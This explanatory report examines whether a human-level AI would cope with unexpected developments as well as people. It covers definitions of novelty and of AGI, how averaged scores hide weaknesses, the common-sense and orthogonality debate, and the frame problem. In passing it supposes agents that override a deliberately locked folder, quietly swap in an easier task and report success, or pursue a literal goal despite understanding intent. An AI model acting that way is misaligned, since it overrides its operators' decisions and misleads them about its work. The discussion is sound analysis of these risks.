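# Would a Human-Level AI Handle the Unexpected as Well as People Do, and How Is That Measured?

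## What counts as an unexpected development, and what does reacting well involve?

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree on how to judge whether an AI has reached that level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This report examines the claim that a human-level AI would handle unexpected developments at least as well as people do, and that a superintelligence would have at least ordinary common sense.

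A closed road is one example of an unexpected development. On the night of 14 February 2026, an Amazon driver was trying to reach Foulness Island, in Essex on the east coast of England, but the road bridge to the island was closed for the night. The driver followed a satellite-navigation route onto the Broomway, a tidal path about 600 years old that the coastguard considers fit only for walkers with a guide. The van got stuck in the mud as the tide came in, and the driver abandoned it and walked back to shore, according to WSOC-TV's *Stuck in the mud*. People themselves sometimes fall short of the standard implied by "as well as people do".

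Plans to rely on AI assume that it will handle the unexpected about as well as people do. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, pointed to society's growing dependence on self-driving vehicles, planetary robots and military drones, and argued that every such system will eventually meet a situation where its expertise is incomplete or wrong. Dependence is growing in office work too. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, observe that users once spelled out the steps of a task but now let the software decide how to do it.

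People who argue that AI is dangerous also assume an answer, though not always the same one. Those who fear that an AI could outmanoeuvre every attempt to switch it off assume that it copes very well with surprises. Others fear that it would carry out an instruction in an absurd and destructive way, and they seem to assume either that it lacks common sense or that it has common sense but doesn't act on it. These last two assumptions are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

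In this report, a model is a trained program that takes an input, such as text or camera images, and produces an output. An agent is an AI system that takes actions in steps, using tools or an environment, to reach a goal. Examples include a self-driving van and a program that types commands into a computer until a job is finished. A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs or test environments, with known right outcomes, that researchers use to score different systems in the same way.

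### Unexpected to whom

An unexpected development, or novelty, is a change or situation that breaks an assumption on which a system's plan or training relied. SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, uses a similar definition, which *NovPhy* (2023) reports as a situation that violates a stated or unstated assumption in an agent's model of the world. The Amazon driver's original plan presumably assumed an open bridge, so the closure was an unexpected development for the driver, but not for someone who had no reason to be on the island that night. *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for agents that must handle novelty, also treats novelty as relative to the agent.

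That still leaves open whose assumption has to break. Suppose an AI agent had been driving the van. If its designers never thought about tidal paths, the Broomway is unexpected to them. If the recorded journeys, images and text it learned from contain nothing like a road that the sea covers, the situation is absent from its training data. The situation is surprising to the agent at that moment only if it registers that something is wrong, for instance because the view from its cameras stops matching its predictions.

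A situation can be unforeseen by the designers, missing from the training data, or surprising to the agent without being all three. If a model learned from a large part of the internet, its training data may include many accounts of drownings on the Broomway, even if its designers never considered the place. Designers may also foresee closed bridges and write a rule for them, although no closed bridge appears in the data. The worst combination for the van is a scene that is missing from the data and raises no alarm. The agent could mistake wet sand under headlights for wet tarmac and drive on with full confidence. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* makes the general point that unknown inputs need not appear uncertain to a learning system. False alarms also happen, for example when a smear on the lens makes a familiar road look strange.

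A real accident had much the same structure. On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, after following Google Maps onto a bridge that had partly collapsed in 2013. His family's lawsuit alleges that Google had been told of the collapse but had not updated its maps (Schoenbaum 2023). It was dark and raining, and the barricades that normally blocked the road were missing after being vandalized, according to Mahoning Matters. If the allegation is right, Google had the information, but its route did not reflect it and nothing alerted anyone to the discrepancy.

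Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, worked out distinctions of this kind mathematically. They start from a record E of every world state that the agent has met so far, and a function D that measures how unlike two states are for the purposes of the task. A new state w′ is a world novelty if even the most similar state in the record is too far from it:

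min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over all w in E, where δ is a threshold that depends on the task.

An observation novelty passes the same kind of test, applied to sensor data. An agent novelty is a state that the agent cannot match to anything it knows, or that it flags as new. If the agent confidently mistakes the state for something it knows, there is no agent novelty, however strange the state is. The framework calls a novelty "ignored" when something new happens in the world or in the observations and the agent does not register it, and "imperceptible" when the world is new but the sensors show nothing new. A "faux" novelty is a false alarm. The record E corresponds roughly to the training data, and agent novelty to surprise in the moment.

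That scheme has no separate place for the designer. François Chollet added one in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by distinguishing the ability to cope with situations new to the system ("system-centric generalisation") from the ability to cope with situations new to both the system and its developer ("developer-aware generalisation"). The distinction affects how to interpret a success. If an engineer wrote a rule against driving on tidal flats into the van's software, the van's good behaviour at the Broomway is evidence of the engineer's foresight, but little evidence of how the van would handle a hazard the engineer missed.

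Not every novelty calls for a reaction. Boult and colleagues tried their framework on CartPole, a standard toy problem in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They changed the physics under a near-optimal controller with fixed beliefs about it, then measured the controller's regret, which is the loss from the action it took minus the loss from the best available action. To their surprise, reasonable changes to gravity or the pole's length made no difference, even though the controller kept calculating with the old values. A steady sideways force on the cart did worsen its performance, and a stronger force worsened it more. Once that force exceeded the controller's own push, no action could keep the pole from falling. A fair comparison between people and machines therefore needs surprises that matter and that can be overcome. Singh and colleagues met this requirement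 by keeping a changed task only if the old solution failed in it and an adjusted solution succeeded.

### From noticing to a new plan

Langley illustrates a good reaction with an underwater vehicle designed for shallow coastal water that strays into a region with different currents, rocks and kelp. Langley argues that, besides the part that does its ordinary work, the vehicle needs parts for monitoring, diagnosis and repair. Monitoring compares observations with expectations and might find that the vehicle is veering to the right. Diagnosis generates possible causes, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and selects among them. Repair then changes the faulty piece of expertise. The right change depends on the diagnosis, since a controller that allows for currents is a poor remedy for a misaligned propeller.

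Singh and colleagues apply the same sequence to software agents that work by typing commands. In their simplest example, an agent usually saves a file to a certain folder as part of a task, and the experimenters make that folder read-only. They don't change the instruction or the marking, and they don't tell the agent about the change. The agent has to recognise that something is different, diagnose which of its assumptions has failed, revise its strategy and finish the original task. It can go wrong at any of these steps, and the errors look quite different to an observer.

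An agent that doesn't notice an unexpected development carries on as before. It reports that it has saved the file, or it drives onto the sand at normal speed. Failing to notice isn't always a failure of intelligence, because people can only judge the evidence that reaches them, and on the Hickory road there was very little to notice.

An agent that fails to diagnose a problem often repeats the same command after receiving an error message. Singh and colleagues found that agents that adapted poorly retried failed approaches more often and tended to stop early. An agent can also settle on the wrong cause. It might conclude from the failed save that the disk is full and start deleting files, even though the disk has space.

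Revision can fail even when the diagnosis is right. The Essex driver seems to be an example, as far as the reports allow a judgement. The bridge was clearly closed, but the driver's alternative depended on a new assumption, that a route on the navigation screen would carry a van, and this assumption was worse than the one it replaced.

Reacting well also involves keeping to the original goal and its limits. An agent may swap the task for an easier one and report success, or it may reach the goal by doing something that the person who set the task would never have allowed. Singh and colleagues define adaptation as "task-consistent recovery", meaning that the agent revises its strategy and completes the original task, by whatever route. In the folder example, they accept restoring write access as a good solution, which it is in their test environment. On a company's server, however, somebody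 may have locked the folder on purpose, and the same command would override that decision. They warn that an agent can complete a task through harmful actions or by breaching constraints, and they want evaluations to look at behaviour as well as outcomes.

Reacting well may also mean not finishing the task. With the bridge shut for the night, it was probably sensible to go home and deliver the parcel in the morning. Later, with the tide coming in, the driver did react well by abandoning the van and getting to land. Both choices would count as failures on a benchmark that counts completed deliveries. The test's designers have to decide in advance which limits take priority over finishing the task, something people decide partly by common sense.

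Speed matters at every stage of reacting. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022) gives the example of a drone over the Amazon rainforest with a spider's web tangled in one of its rotors. A correct diagnosis is of little use if it comes after the drone has hit the trees.

### Common sense, generalisation and adaptation

"Upon seeing the water, shouldn't common sense have kicked in at some point", asked a social media user quoted in NDTV's report on the Essex incident, *Amazon Delivery Deliver Drives Van Into Water Following GPS In Britain*. In everyday speech, "common sense" covers nearly everything the driver might have done right that night, but it helps to separate three abilities when judging machines.

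Common sense, in the narrower use of the term, is the everyday knowledge and judgement that people take for granted in one another about how things usually go and what usually matters. It includes knowing that tides come in, that vans don't drive on footpaths, and that no parcel is worth drowning for. Its exact definition is disputed.

Generalisation is the ability to apply what one has learned to cases unlike those one learned from. A driver who once sank a wheel into a soft verge can apply that lesson to a tidal flat, even without having seen one before. Chollet describes several degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position shows none, because its method already covers every case. An image classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs after training on many similar ones shows "local" generalisation. A household robot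 that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show "broad" generalisation, since its makers could not have foreseen every kitchen. "Extreme" generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

Adaptation happens during the event. It means noticing the change, finding its cause and revising the plan while keeping the same goal, and it involves learning something one did not know at the start. For example, when a van's tyres begin to sink, the driver concludes that the ground is softer than it looked and reverses before the van gets stuck.

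One ability can stand in for another, so a single good outcome may not show which ability produced it. A driver with enough common sense never goes onto the sand and so never has to adapt to it. A high score for one ability may also be a poor guide to the others. A model might answer correctly on a written test that nobody should drive a van across a mudflat at night, yet fail to apply that knowledge when acting as an agent with a route to follow and a parcel to deliver. Singh and colleagues found a similar gap between competence and adaptation. Success on the ordinary version of a task did not reliably predict success after the environment had changed.

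Researchers also differ on how long the learning should last. Langley asks for a lasting revision of the agent's expertise, which he distinguishes from short-term adjustment. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues (2024) go further, arguing that a fully developed system should be "antifragile", like the immune system, which gets better at handling adverse events by going through them. People often improve in a similar way after a night delivery goes badly on the mud. If a model's parameters stay fixed after training, it starts the next delivery exactly as it started the last one, unless the software around it keeps a record of what happened.

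## Does "human-level" include handling the unexpected by definition?

It may seem unnecessary to test anything, because the term "human-level" appears to contain the answer already. The argument runs as follows:

1. A human-level AI matches people at every cognitive task.
2. Coping with an unexpected development is a cognitive task.
3. So a human-level AI copes with unexpected developments at least as well as people do.

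The conclusion follows from the first two statements, but the argument doesn't establish which systems are human-level. An AI that could do everything a person can do except cope with a closed bridge would not be human-level yet. A company might also announce a human-level AI while using a weaker definition than the one in the first line. Customers who then trusted the system to handle surprises would be relying on something the company never claimed.

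The second statement also has a difficulty. Surprises come up during other tasks and aren't a separate task like chess or translation. Saying that an AI matches people at driving could mean that it does as well overall across a year of deliveries, or that it does as well on every kind of night, including one when the bridge is shut. The conclusion follows only in the second, stricter sense.

### "All", "virtually all" and "most"

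Some definitions of AGI include every human cognitive skill. For example, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one under which an AI reaches AGI when it performs all of these skills better than the smartest humans. If coping with surprises is a cognitive skill, this definition includes it.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence more or less implies handling the unexpected well. Its phrase "virtually all domains" allows some exceptions, but surprises turn up in nearly every domain, from surgery to haulage, so a system that handled them badly would probably fall short in too many domains to qualify. A superintelligence would not have to foresee everything. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that no AI could make a single plan that covers every possibility, but argues that it could adapt to new situations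 faster than its human opponents. Expert game players similarly beat novices without having worked out a winning line from the first move.

Definitions of human-level AI are usually looser. *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, calls a system a "competent AGI" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. It also treats two abilities as prerequisites for generality: learning new tasks, and knowing when to ask a person for help. Both would help a system handle the unexpected. But a system could meet the threshold on most tasks and still do badly wherever something unexpected happens, so "competent AGI" doesn't by definition include handling the unexpected as well as people do. "AGI" alone implies even less in this scheme, because the lowest general level, "emerging AGI", only requires a system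 to equal or slightly beat an unskilled person. The paper placed ChatGPT at that level in 2023.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this scheme for treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many tasks an agent has mastered. Their scale would give a better idea of how many tasks an agent hasn't mastered, but it wouldn't show which ones.

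OpenAI's charter, as Morris and colleagues quote it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could outperform humans economically and still handle the unexpected worse than they do. Suppose an AI driver saves its owner £3 per delivery compared with a human driver who never loses a van, but once in 20,000 deliveries it drives a £40,000 van off a closed bridge into the sea. The lost vans cost £2 per delivery, so the owner still gains £1 each time, even though the AI handles closed bridges much worse than the human does. "Highly autonomous" suggests that AGI must handle some surprises, since a system that needs rescuing at every surprise is hardly autonomous, but the definition sets no limit on how much rescuing is allowed.

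Other definitions centre on learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* described AGI systems as able to learn to deal with problems that "they didn't know about at the time of their creation". This definition explicitly includes new problems but doesn't require a system to handle them as well as people do. The roboticist Murray Shanahan adds a human standard by defining AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. His definition sets no requirement for speed, however, so a system that needed a million attempts to learn about tides would satisfy it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, includes the efficiency of learning in its definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asks for "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human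 intelligence". Of the definitions here that don't simply require human-level AI to do everything people can, Marcus's comes closest to guaranteeing that it would handle the unexpected as well as people do, because resourcefulness is largely a matter of what someone does when a plan fails, but it is also one of the hardest to turn into a test.

### How an average can hide a weakness

Suppose that a test measures ten abilities, gives them equal weight and sets the human level at 100 for each. A system scores 105 on nine of them and 55 on the tenth, which is dealing with novelty. Its average is

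(9 × 105 + 55) / 10 = 1000 / 10 = 100,

exactly the human level. A modest lead of five points on each of the other abilities is enough to cancel a deficit of 45. Anyone who saw only the average couldn't distinguish this system from one that scored 100 on everything.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of universal intelligence (2007) has this problem even though novelty is at the heart of it. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measure it with a weighted sum:

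Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), taken over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in the environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The agent isn't told which environment it is in and has to find out by acting, so in that sense every environment is new to it. But an agent could equal a person's total by doing better in some environments and worse in others, so a human-level total doesn't guarantee that it handles the unexpected as well as a person does. The measure also gives less weight to surprises that arrive partway through a task. A program for an environment whose rules change usually has to contain both sets of rules and the moment of the switch. If that adds 20 bits, the environment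 counts about a million times less than it would without the change.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, takes this kind of averaging to an extreme. He argues that AI may already be smarter than any individual person when averaged over all possible problems, because one machine can in principle combine skills such as translating between hundreds of languages and winning most games. He also objects to using "human-level AI" and "AGI" interchangeably. In his terms, an AGI can learn anything learnable, which no person can, whereas a human-level AI might be unable to multiply 317 by 913 because most people can't do that in their heads. It might also make mistakes that people make, such as following a navigation screen onto the Broomway.

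*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) guards against the problem better. It defines AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it adapts tests that psychologists use on people. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of the score, and AGI requires 100%. Since no ability can add more than 10%, the imaginary system above would score about 95.5% and fail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sorts definitions of AGI into families, also describes this approach as requiring parity across the whole profile of abilities.

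Their 100% mark therefore includes a narrow test of coping with change. "Adaptation" is worth 1%, and the example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, hears only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the tester changes the rule without warning. Commonsense knowledge is worth 2%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in total, with full marks for common sense and none for adaptation. A system that passed everything would have to notice a changed sorting rule, but it might not notice wet sand. A system could also score 99% with no ability to adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide a critical failure, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

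Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to build the warning into the score. He takes a range of averages, starting with the ordinary one and penalizing low scores progressively more, and then averages the results. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (his figure for the ordinary average) to 24%, mainly because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. The size of the drop depends partly on the method. The geometric mean, one of the averages that penalizes low scores more, is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. Choosing a number a thousand times larger would roughly double GPT-5's 16% on that measure.

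Stricter averages also fall only slightly when a weakness is serious but not total. For nine scores of 105 and one of 55, the geometric mean is 98.4 and the harmonic mean is 96.25. A buyer could easily dismiss a result about 2 or 4 points below 100, and only the minimum score, 55, makes the problem obvious.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind (March 2026) divide cognition into ten faculties and compare a system with a sample of adults on each one, instead of giving a single total. They say a system that lags behind people in any faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. Their list covers much of what reacting well to the unexpected requires. Attention includes noticing changes in the environment, metacognition includes noticing one's own errors, and executive functions include switching to a different way of thinking. The list also includes solving everyday problems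 with common sense.

This comes closer to making the conclusion true by definition, but averaging can still hide a weakness within a faculty. Flexible thinking is one of six executive functions on the list, and the paper describes combining the results of all a faculty's tests as the simplest way to score it. Strong planning could then make up for rigid thinking. Separate scores also don't show whether a system can use its abilities together, in the right order and in time. The paper treats response speed as an additional measurement and stresses that tests of cognition can't replace tests of the whole system in the setting where people will use it.

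### Is coping with surprises "AI-complete"?

The older term "AI-complete" links general intelligence with the unexpected. Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would require solving the central problem of AI, building a machine with human-level intelligence. The usual candidates include vision, understanding natural language, and dealing with unexpected circumstances while solving a real-world problem.

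The name is an analogy with "NP-complete" in computing theory. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. The corresponding claim about surprises would be that a machine able to cope with any of them could do anything else that takes human intelligence.

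There is a reasonable informal case that "human-level" includes handling the unexpected. A surprise might require almost any skill. A stranded driver may need to read a warning sign, persuade a farmer to fetch a tractor, estimate how fast the water is rising or decide whether a locked gate is there for safety. If no one can list the necessary skills in advance, a fixed collection of special-purpose programs will eventually lack one it needs.

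However, researchers have proved mathematically that any NP-complete problem can be converted into any other, and no comparable proof links handling surprises to the rest of intelligence. Language translation was another popular candidate for a problem that requires human-level AI, yet machines became useful translators long before anyone could plausibly call them human-level. They still failed on the hardest cases, such as a joke that depends on knowing the speaker's family. Systems may similarly learn to handle a large share of the surprises in one occupation while failing at those outside it.

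Even a proof that coping with surprises requires general intelligence would only partly support the argument from definition. It would show that a machine that copes with all surprises is generally intelligent, but the argument needs the converse, that a generally intelligent machine copes with surprises. People who call the problem AI-complete have usually assumed the converse.

### Would a superintelligence have common sense?

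Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, thinks many stories about dangerous AI contradict themselves. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he discusses machines that flood a town when told to maintain the water level behind a dam, or wire people up to feel permanent pleasure when told to make them happy. Such a machine would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains yet unable to understand a simple request. Pinker considers weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means to be part of intelligence, so in his view a machine that couldn't do these things wouldn't be superintelligent.

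The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She criticizes an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which a superintelligent climate system decides to restore carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of people. Mitchell objects that the machines in such stories have superhuman abilities and a computer's speed and precision but lack basic common sense. She goes further than Pinker by arguing that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that pure rationality can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's thinking and goals.

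Bostrom replies that the machine in these stories needn't have misunderstood anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considers an AI whose final goal is to make people happy, and which finds that the most effective way is to put electrodes in their brains. The AI may know that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is to make people happy in the sense written into its code, and it uses its knowledge of what they meant only to reach that goal. This argument draws on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

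Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the same distinction. In a note added in 2024 to his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he says the essay is about how much has to go into a machine's goals, whatever the machine can understand. He rejects the reading, often cited, that it predicted machines would fail to understand human values. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), says that a machine could recognise every problem it was causing for people and carry on, because its objective gave those problems no weight.

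People can understand what others want without being motivated to do it. A tax adviser may know exactly what legislators intended and use a loophole anyway, and a good fraudster understands the victim very well.

So the two sides agree more than the tone of the debate suggests. Both expect a superintelligence to know that nobody wants a flooded town, and neither would call a machine superintelligent if it flooded one out of ignorance. The evidence so far fits that expectation. Hendrycks and colleagues gave full marks for commonsense knowledge even to GPT-4, a 2023 model that scored only 27% overall, so at least the part of common sense that written questions can test seems to come early. Both sides also think it would be bad engineering to give a powerful machine a fixed, literal objective. Pinker expects engineers to avoid this, as they do with other technology, by testing systems before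 putting them in charge. Russell isn't confident that they will, and proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do.

The two sides disagree about whether understanding a request brings the motive to act on it. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell reply that a machine can interpret a request correctly and still not act on it. This works well against Pinker's point about interpretation, but less well against Mitchell, who doubts that goals and understanding can be separated so neatly. Her evidence comes from human minds, though, and the orthogonality thesis is about every possible mind. The thesis is also limited to which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, and doesn't establish which ones a particular way of training will tend to produce.

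Whether a superintelligence has common sense by definition therefore depends on which part of common sense is meant. It would know that people don't consider a parcel worth drowning for, but definitions based on ability don't guarantee that it would give that fact any weight when choosing a route. Burnell and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's abilities from its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do, and leave propensities out of their ten faculties.

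The difference is hard to see from an agent's actions. An agent that unlocks a folder on a company's server may not have realised that somebody could have locked it on purpose, or it may have realised this and gone ahead anyway. The log could look the same in both cases, but teaching the agent more about how offices work would help only in the first.

### One mind or many services

In all these arguments, AI is a single mind that either has an ability or lacks it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating, designing a part or planning a route. Some would develop new services. Together, the services could surpass people at virtually any task, although none would be a general intelligence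 with goals of its own.

Whether such a collection counts as human-level depends on what one treats as the system. The route planner alone would fail nearly every definition above, but the whole collection might pass. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a system together with its built-in tools, partly because it is becoming impractical to separate a model from the components around it. By that standard, Drexler's services could together have human-level ability, and the argument from definition would apply only to the collection.

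The services that build other services would then have to handle novelty. If vans kept getting stuck on tidal paths, the collection could produce a tide-checking service for every van to use. This may be a better long-term response than most haulage firms manage with human drivers. But it does little for the first van unless a service already on board can detect that something is wrong and send the problem to the right place. A surprise that falls outside every existing service's job is difficult to handle, because each service may do its own job correctly while none detects the problem.

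Common sense could also be a service. Drexler suggested that machines could learn to predict what people would approve of, and that other systems could use these predictions as a guide. Designers would then have to close the gap between understanding and motivation. The approval service might correctly predict that nobody wants the van on the sand, but that only helps if the route planner has to check the prediction and can't override it.

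The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that choose their own actions would tend to displace systems that only give advice, because they learn more by acting and don't have to wait for a person. If that is right, economic pressure favours giving the whole delivery to one agent, which then has to cope on its own when the bridge is closed.

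## Is there a reason in principle why machines could not match people here?

Some philosophers, mathematicians and biologists argue that no computer program could cope with the unexpected as people do. If they are right, a human-level AI in the strict sense can't exist. Their arguments usually start from a real difficulty, such as the impossibility of listing everything that might go wrong. But people may face the same difficulty, so each argument also needs a premise that people have something machines must lack.

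### The frame problem in logic

In the 1960s, many AI researchers hoped to give a machine its knowledge as statements in formal logic, from which it could deduce what to do. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a problem with this plan when they tried to prove that one person could phone another after looking up the number. The proof failed until they added a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after opening the phone book.

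The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Frame Problem*, illustrates the difficulty with two rules:

- After a robot paints an object a certain colour, the object has that colour.
- After a robot moves an object to a certain place, the object is in that place.

Suppose a red box is in the house, and the robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue box in the garden. The rules only prove that there is a box in the garden, because they leave open whether moving a box changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms", which state what each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra statements. A household robot that can perform 200 actions and has to track 1,000 properties would need nearly 200,000 of them, most too obvious for people to state.

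Designers would prefer a single rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because in it a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, and conclusions drawn from this rule must be withdrawn if, say, the box falls into a pot of paint on its way to the garden. Researchers therefore developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which new facts can cancel old conclusions. The Encyclopedia considers the logical problem more or less solved. The problem affected only programs that reason from explicit statements, so it gives no general reason why machines should do worse than people.

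McCarthy and Hayes also noticed a difficulty more closely related to unexpected events. However many reasons you list for why a phone call might fail, such as a page torn out of the phone book or a broken phone system, it is easy to think of another. They tentatively proposed letting the machine conclude that a call "normally" goes through unless it has information to the contrary. Drivers make the same assumption about bridges, which saves them from checking every bridge before setting out but doesn't help them decide which signs of trouble to look for on the way.

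### Knowing what is relevant

The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this into a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on it too. The robot knows this but hasn't worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room ignoring thousands of irrelevant ones until the bomb explodes.

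Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He argued that nobody can say in advance which facts will matter. A tide table, for example, is irrelevant to delivering parcels until a bridge closes. The hard part is knowing what to look for, not searching a large memory quickly, as the Encyclopedia points out. A search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody first has to think of combining the two words.

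Fodor took this as a fundamental barrier to explaining human thought as computation. His argument separates people from machines only if people find what is relevant, from anywhere in their knowledge, in a way that no computation could. The best reply is that people use rough shortcuts and often miss things, including things in plain view. Fodor answered that pointing to human limits doesn't explain how the shortcuts determine what to leave out. That is a fair objection to a theory of the mind, but a weaker reason to expect machines to fail, because people manage with shortcuts that nobody can explain, and a machine might too.

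Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars suggested replacing a central process that checks everything with many specialist processes working in parallel. Each looks for what matters in its own area, and the most relevant results become available to all the others. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes the connection between the philosophers' objections and the original puzzle as superficial. Most of the argument concerned programs that store their beliefs as sentences, although some philosophers think neural networks face a version of the problem.

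### Dreyfus and skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, argued that people avoid the problem because, once skilled, they mostly don't follow rules, even unconsciously. In his view, an experienced driver who feels the van begin to sink eases off the accelerator without applying a rule about tyres and sand.

Dreyfus also argued that rules for relevance could never be complete. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it matters that the cup can now hold tea if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf is now clear if it is cleaning. The robot therefore has to recognise its context by picking out the relevant features, but which features are relevant depends on some wider context. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts". He thought people avoid it because their bodies, needs and habits already make some things matter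 to them, so they never have to work out what situation they are in from outside it.

The argument assumes that bodily know-how can't be written as rules and that machines have nothing else to go on. Alan Turing answered a similar argument in 1950 by saying that our failure to find the rules behind some behaviour doesn't show that there are none. Machine learning has since provided a better reply, because engineers no longer have to write the rules. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, who are sceptical about human-level AI, mention four-legged robots that learn a fast, steady gait from the forces they sense through their feet. The computer still follows rules for adding and multiplying numbers, but nobody has given it a rule about where to put the robot's feet on soft ground, which is the kind of rule Dreyfus mainly argued against.

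Dreyfus didn't think learning alone was enough. In the 1992 edition of his book on the limits of computers, he argued that a neural network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a similar body. He also complained that Rodney Brooks's early robots, which reacted directly to their surroundings instead of reasoning about them, responded only to fixed features and not to changes in what those features meant. But he admired Walter Freeman's work on brain dynamics, in which past experience shapes how a system classifies and responds to what it meets. Dreyfus's argument against systems that learn is therefore a claim about how much of a human body and life they need. It counts more against a model trained only on text than against a robot that can sense its wheels slipping, but it doesn't rule out either.

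### Have language models escaped the frame problem?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It has no list of facts to update after every action, so the logical frame problem doesn't arise for it in its old form. During training, it also learns how to weigh the earlier words in a text for each prediction, rather than following written rules about what is relevant.

Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, gives the example of a colleague's dinner invitation. People know to bring a gift, whether the invitation is an email or a remark in a corridor, and the gift might be wine or a toy for the colleague's child. Miracchi argues that intelligent agents respond to what such things mean, while a computation responds only to formal features that stand in for the meaning, which makes AI systems brittle outside narrow conditions. Current language models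 have little trouble with invitations in unusual wording, so formal processing can handle more than her argument suggests. She is optimistic that people will build machines that solve the problem, but thinks they will have to study how computation, body and environment work together instead of assuming that thought is just computation.

Still, a language model may do well because people have already solved much of the problem for it by leaving most irrelevant details out of what they write. A report of a drowning on a tidal path mentions the tide and leaves out the colour of the victim's car. A model trained on millions of such reports can learn what people usually consider relevant and still be unable to work out what matters in a situation nobody has described.

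Written tests have the same weakness. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) presents the frame problem to language models as a written prompt, without worked examples. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can sort the facts it is given. But whoever wrote the prompt had already reduced the world to a few paragraphs, while Dennett's robots had to deal with a whole room.

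Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues make the general version of this objection in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They say that living things inhabit a "large world" of vague and incomplete cues and must turn it into definite problems before they can reason about it. Algorithms, in their view, never face this task because they inhabit a "small world" where every problem is already well defined. They apply this argument to neural networks as well as rule-based programs.

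That describes a chatbot answering an exam question better than it describes an agent at work. When Singh and colleagues made a folder read-only without telling the agent, it had to discover from a failed command that file permissions mattered. An agent that does so has solved a small instance of the relevance problem, whatever one calls the process inside it. How often agents manage this, and how far from familiar cases, has to be tested because the philosophical argument can't settle it.

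### Can mathematics describe an open world?

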